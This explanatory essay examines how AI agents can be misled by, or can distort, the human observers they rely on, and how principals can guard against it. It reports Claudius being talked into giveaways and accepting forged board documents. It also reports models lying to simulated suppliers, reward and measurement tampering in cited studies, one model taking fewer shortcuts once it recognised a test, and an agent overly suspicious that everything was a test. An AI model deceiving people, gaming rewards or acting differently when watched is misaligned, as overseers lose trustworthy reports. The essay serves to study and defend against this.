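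Artists have gone further and tried to damage training data. In January 2024, researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a program that subtly alters a picture so that an AI trained on it learns the wrong thing. People downloaded it about 250,000 times in five days, though that figure doesn't measure how many people used it. Most of these artists were objecting to companies that had taken their work without paying, whereas an observer has agreed to supply data.

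An observer who wants to protect their job can withhold useful information without lying. A technician can report that a gauge is blocked without mentioning that they knew because the needle wasn't moving. The agent gets a correct answer but learns little from it, and the principal can't easily distinguish this technician from one who has nothing more to say. Paying extra for explanations would help, but a technician who expects those explanations to eliminate their job will want much more money than one who doesn't.

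### Remedies that researchers have tested

Mori told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". Researchers have tested several partial solutions, mostly in short experiments that measured attention or reliance on a machine rather than how skill changed over years.

Having people do the work themselves from time to time can make them more alert. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had volunteers monitor automated engine checks in a flight simulation while doing other tasks. At first, all of them missed many of the automation's failures. Some then did the engine checks by hand for ten minutes, and they caught significantly more failures after the automation took over again. Ten minutes is too short to rebuild a lost skill, so the manual work probably helped by restoring attention.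 Bajaj and Sakran recommend that medical trainees regularly handle cases without AI, much as American regulators advise pilots to fly by hand at times, but Bajaj and Sakran offer no measurements of the effect.

Rotating people between work with and without AI doesn't seem to guarantee that they keep their skill. The Polish and Japanese doctors both rotated this way, but only the Polish doctors' detection rate fell. However, neither study compared rotation with using AI all the time.

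Asking people for their judgement before showing them the AI's makes them more independent, but not always more accurate. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to commit to a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer than the others. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had better results in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people. Designs that made people think before relying on the AI, such as having them decide first, reduced how often they followed its wrong advice. People disliked the designs that reduced this most. Neither experiment tested whether participants kept their skills for longer.

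Changing what the AI tells people has the clearest measured effect on learning. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey an ordinary chatbot, a tutoring version or no AI while they practised mathematics. The tutoring version withheld the answers and gave hints that teachers had helped to prepare.

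| | Practice with AI, compared with no AI | Later exam without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutoring version | 127% better | About the same |

The tutoring version avoided nearly all of the harm. It greatly improved practice scores but didn't improve exam results. An employer who judged trainees by their work with AI would have badly overestimated what they had learned.

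Regular tests without AI would correct that impression. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and looked for signs of AI use in their practice records, such as more solutions that were correct on the first try. The results suggest that qualifying contests that ban AI admit people who use it alongside their own practice and screen out those who use it as a substitute. This evidence is indirect because Yao had to infer who used AI. Tests also only identify a missing skill and don't restore it.

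An agent could give its observers some practice during ordinary work. It could ask the technician what is wrong with the pump before giving its own diagnosis, and later tell the technician what the repair crew found when it opened the pump. According to Bainbridge, this kind of knowledge develops through use and feedback, and the technician would get both. The extra question would add a minute or two of paid time to each visit. That is a small expense for a technician who will visit the same station for years, but probably a waste for someone hired through an app to read one gauge once.

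## Can the agent distort what its observers tell it?

A technician's careful report is of little use to an agent that would believe a stranger's false claim just as readily. In 2025, staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent months making false claims to an agent that ran a small shop in their San Francisco office. Journalists at The Wall Street Journal then did the same.

The agent itself can also distort observers' reports. It often chooses whom to ask, what to ask and whom to pay. If its training rewards it for favorable reports, it may learn to elicit them without producing good results.

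### A shopkeeper that believed its customers

The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Andon Labs, which later set up Andon Market, restocked it. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a messaging app.

Anthropic reported that customers talked Claudius into handing out discount codes and giving things away, including a tungsten cube. One customer pointed out that a discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when 99% of customers were Anthropic employees. Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, then brought them back within days.

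Claudius also rejected a true report in favor of its own false record. It had invented a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed out that there was no such person, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, for which the company switched to newer models and made several other changes. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent, Seymour Cash, became its chief executive and had to approve financial decisions. After Seymour Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the business made steady weekly profits from October 2025.

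Seymour Cash was less useful than these figures suggest. It approved about eight times as many lenient requests as it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic attributes more of the change to the compulsory research, and notes that employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

Claudius still accepted claims that it couldn't look up. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, one employee said, without any evidence, that everyone in their part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague called Mihir had suggested. Claudius believed it, and after someone proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", it announced that Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to step in.

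Looking up a price gives the agent a second source that the customer doesn't control. Asking Seymour Cash did not provide such a source, because both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. Their agreement was little better evidence than one agent's judgment alone.

### Forged documents at The Wall Street Journal

Anthropic then let the Journal's newsroom test the system. According to Wilkins, in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, the agent at first refused to order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". Then about 70 journalists joined the Slack channel:

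1. The reporter Katherine Long, after an exchange of 140 messages, persuaded the agent to make everything free for two hours as an economic experiment.
2. Another journalist told it that charging for goods at any time broke company policy, and prices soon fell to zero. Others got it to order wine, a live fish and the PlayStation.
3. Seymour Cash ended the free offer.
4. Long sent forged documents in which "the board" suspended Seymour Cash's powers and all sales for profit. Seymour Cash resisted at first, then gave in, and everything was free again.

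After three weeks the business was about $1,000 in debt.

Someone who wants free snacks may say that charging breaks the rules whether or not it does. Such a claim has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it shouldn't have changed the agent's beliefs. The documents were hardly better evidence, because they came from someone trying to get the prices cut. The agent needed to ask the Journal's managers through a channel the journalists couldn't intercept.

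Newer agents seem harder to fool in this way. When Fortune's staff tested Vendo before their June 2026 conference, one editor sent it a forged letter on a hotel's letterhead that named senior colleagues and included instructions to treat a request as official. Lichtenberg reports that Vendo refused. But the staff had also been asking for firearms and marijuana, and an agent can refuse a forbidden item without noticing that the letter is forged. A false report about something harmless, such as the number of chairs in a room, would be a better test.

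### Too much suspicion

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and be too suspicious of what it is told. In the Vending-Bench 2 test, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, and some suppliers act against its interests, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 summarised a post about Claude Fable 5.2 by Andon Labs, which runs the test, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (November 2026). According to the summary, the model suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up, that customers' complaints were exam questions and that its trading partners were fake. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and came 12th.

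The model was right that it was in a test, and the rules say suppliers may cheat or go bankrupt. Its caution may also have had other causes. But the same habit would be dangerous in a real warehouse. Suppose the loading bay is clear 95% of the time and a careful observer reports that it is blocked. The agent's estimate of the chance that it is clear should fall to 50%. An agent that dismisses the report as part of a test will keep its estimate at 95% and send the truck.

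### Asking until someone says "yes"

Even an agent that weights each report correctly can go wrong by choosing which reports to count. Suppose the agent treats a "no" as a failed attempt and keeps asking other observers until one says "yes". The observers are all careful. They say "yes" for 95% of clear bays and 5% of blocked ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Most people the agent will ask | Chance of getting a "yes" if clear | Chance of getting a "yes" if blocked | Ratio of a "yes" | Chance of a clear bay after "yes", from 50% |
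|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 19 | 95% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 10% | 10 | 91% |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 23% | 4.4 | 82% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 64% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 92% | 1.1 | 52% |

If the agent is willing to ask 50 people, it will nearly always get a "yes", so the "yes" is almost no evidence. An agent that aims to send trucks and habitually retries will have this bias even if nobody designed it in.

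The extra questions do no harm if the agent counts every answer. One "no" and one "yes" cancel out. After four "no" answers and then a "yes", the odds are about 6,900 to 1 against the bay being clear. An agent that remembered only the last answer would instead put the chance that the bay is clear at 95%. Asking again also makes sense if the van may have left in the meantime, but then the earlier answers describe an earlier moment.

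The agent can introduce a similar bias by choosing whom to ask. Suppose half of the bays are clear, and the agent prefers whichever observer leads to more completed deliveries. Per 100 questions, the careful observer leads to 47.5 deliveries and 2.5 stuck trucks. The observer who says "yes" in a fifth of cases whether or not the bay is clear leads to 48 deliveries and 12 stuck trucks. This second observer gets more of the work, because stuck trucks affect the agent's choice only if somebody told it to count them.

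An agent may also lie to people to get a favorable answer. In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* reported that all three models lied to simulated suppliers. Opus 5.5, for example, was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier it was paying $1.00, a discount it had requested but not received. The competitor matched the false price. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could currently read or the model's reasoning showed it had made the number up.

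The highest earner, GPT-6 Astra, never lied, so lying wasn't necessary to do well. The test involved haggling rather than requests for facts, so it is only indirect evidence about observers. But a model that invents a rival's price could also falsely tell an observer that a colleague has already found the bay clear, which would make it easier for the observer to say yes.

### Paying only for welcome answers

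On RentAHuman, the agent that asks a question can also review the answer and release the payment. Suppose an agent pays $10 for a report that a delivery bay is "clear", because the delivery can then go ahead, but treats a report of "blocked" as an unfinished job and pays nothing. If half of the bays are clear, an honest observer earns an average of $5 a visit, while someone who always reports "clear" earns $10 each time without visiting the bay. Honest people will either learn to say "clear" or stop applying.

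The agent's records would then look excellent, because nearly every observer would report success and nobody would be left to contradict them. The two studies of RentAHuman's listings don't show how often this happens, because neither compared the answers that requesters paid for with those they rejected.

### When training rewards the report

Developers often train a model by rewarding behaviour they want. Reward tampering means interfering with whatever produces the reward, for example by overwriting a bad score in a file. Measurement tampering means interfering with the evidence behind the reward, for example by persuading an observer to type "clear". Someone may have tampered with a measurement in this way in Paris by heating the thermometer.

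Training can teach a model to distort its observers' reports without the model planning it. The model tries many variations, observers report on the results, and training makes whatever came before a good report more likely. If moving a van takes an hour and asking a leading question gets an equally good report in a second, training will favour the question unless something penalises it.

In an early case from 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by asking people which of two short videos looked better. One robot meant to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding it. The researchers solved this by adding lines to the scene that helped people judge depth.

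Language models later learned similar ways to mislead people with words. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models to give answers that people would approve of. The answers became more convincing but no more correct. People given a few minutes to check the answers accepted wrong ones more often than before the training, by 24 percentage points for questions about a text and 18 for computer programs.

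For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained a small model on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were easy to manipulate, the model learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the others normally. An agent that deals with thousands of observers could likewise learn which of them say "yes" under slight pressure. An audit of a few average conversations would probably miss this behaviour.

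In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, from the same year, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model would tamper with its reward. They first trained it on easier ways of gaming a task, then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. It altered the code in 45 of 32,768 trials. The researchers had designed the training to encourage tampering, but they had not trained the model to alter that code.

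These models are now old, and newer ones have more information about how people test them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (November 2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt models into taking a shortcut. The model took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a statement that the task was part of a test of agents' behaviour. The same statement made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%).

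The post describes its results, from a couple of days' work, as tentative. It also reports that the model nearly misled its human observer. Automatic graders had marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, and peralice at first thought the graders were wrong because the model's account of its work sounded honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in the account differed slightly from those in the code, and that the difference mattered. An observer who reads the agent's account before inspecting the work can make the same mistake.

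### Getting a model to say what it knows

Sometimes no observer can see the fact that matters, but an agent with more data could infer it. The principal would then want to ask the agent. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a model to report what it believes even when nobody can check the answer.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem in 2021 with the example of an AI guarding a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, people watching the video will still see a diamond. The AI may have other information that reveals the theft. If someone asks it whether the diamond is safe, it could answer from that information, or it could predict what the people watching would conclude. The two methods give the same answer in every ordinary case, so rewarding correct answers in those cases doesn't favour either.

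Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) express this mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the world as a set of variables linked by cause and effect. A variable is observable to someone who has direct access to it when making a decision, and latent otherwise. An answer is truthful if it gives the variable's real value, and honest if it gives the value to which the model assigns the highest probability.

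Their example of the difference is a football referee who has to decide whether a player is offside. The referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If they make a mistake and the referee repeats it, the decision is honest but not truthful. A second referee has linesmen who are always right, but wrongly believes that they have taken bribes, so disregards their report and disallows a valid goal. This decision is also honest but not truthful. The first referee didn't have enough information, while the second had it but misjudged its source, like an agent that takes every complaint for a test.

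If an infallible video review rewards every correct decision after the match, both referees do best by giving their honest best guess. But people who evaluate an AI's answers are fallible, and two of the paper's theorems concern the consequences.

### What the theorems prove

The first theorem covers evaluators who make predictable mistakes during training. The technician, for example, doesn't know that a still needle means a blocked pipe and reports "normal pressure" every time. An agent with data from the pump can tell that the pressure is probably high and that the technician will write "normal". If training rewards the agent for matching the technician, the best-rewarded answer is "normal". Friedl and colleagues prove that any model that always finds the best-rewarded answer will be dishonest in such cases. They call such a model an evaluation simulator because it gives the answer the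 evaluator believes.

Random mistakes do less damage. If the technician reads gauges correctly but makes a typing error in 5% of reports, the agent can't predict which reports will be wrong, so its best guess at what the technician will write is still the true pressure.

The second theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose the developers train the agent only at stations where engineers have inspected every pipe. An honest model and an evaluation simulator earn the same reward there, and behave differently only when the agent reaches a station with a blocked pipe that nobody has noticed. If the training method does not favor one equally capable model over another, it may produce either one.

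This result is weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests. The second theorem shows that such training can't guarantee an honest model, but it doesn't establish how likely a dishonest one is. The same is largely true of any training goal, because a limited set of training cases never fully determines what a model will do in new ones. The result is still useful because it identifies a plausible alternative to honesty, which is predicting the evaluator's answer. A model may learn that more easily than it learns to report its own belief.

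The theorem also applies only to training methods that evaluate a model by its behaviour. Developers who could read a model's beliefs from its internal workings might be able to tell the two kinds of model apart. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on this but offer no solution.

Both theorems assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables and understand questions the same way. The first theorem also assumes that the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward, so it doesn't cover an agent that tells the technician "the pressure looks normal" before the technician writes anything down. Such an agent could cause the evaluator's mistakes as well as predict them, which is probably worse than the case in the proof.

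### Keeping the agent away from its observers

A principal can take much of this power from the agent by having a separate service question the observers. The agent sends in its question, and the service picks an observer at random, pays the same fee whether the answer is "yes" or "no", and logs every answer. This arrangement worked for Gujarat's auditors, with the agent here in the factory's place. The service can still pay a bonus for accuracy if it depends on back-checks, not the agent's approval. The service shouldn't run on the same model as the agent, or it may fail the way Seymour Cash did.

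Choosing observers at random ignores what the agent may know about which ones are closest or most reliable. To make up for some of this, the service could keep its own accuracy records and draw only from people who have done well on back-checks.

The principal can also fix the questions in advance, much as medical researchers register what they will measure before a trial begins. For the loading bay, the rule might be to ask two people, let each answer "clear", "blocked" or "can't tell", and send the truck only if both say "clear". The agent then can't keep asking until it gets a "clear". Fixing the questions early also gives people time to notice a bad one, such as the robotaxi's, which combined two conditions.

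But a fixed form rules out follow-up questions, which can expose a liar. The service could allow them after recording the observer's first answer. Anyone reviewing the log could then see whether the answer changed and what the agent said just before it did.

The principal should keep some reports hidden from the agent. It can collect these by sending its own observers to a random sample of the bays the agent asked about, at about the same time. Suppose the agent's reports describe 90% of the bays as clear, but 100 hidden reports describe only 70% as clear. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about six points, so something is wrong with the questions, the observers or the agent. At $10 a visit, the check costs $1,000.

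Hidden reports lose this value if the developers use them to train the agent, because training will then also favour whatever makes those reports look good. The principal can use them to decide whether to keep the agent running, and should keep some from ever affecting training. It also shouldn't announce which tasks it will check, since Fable 5.2 took far fewer shortcuts on tasks it recognised as tests.

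A second technician with the same gap in their knowledge will also write "normal" when the needle isn't moving, whether or not the agent sees the report. To detect this mistake, the principal has to pay someone to open the pipe at a few randomly chosen stations. The inspections would show how often the agent repeats the technicians' mistake, though its answers about the other stations could still be wrong.
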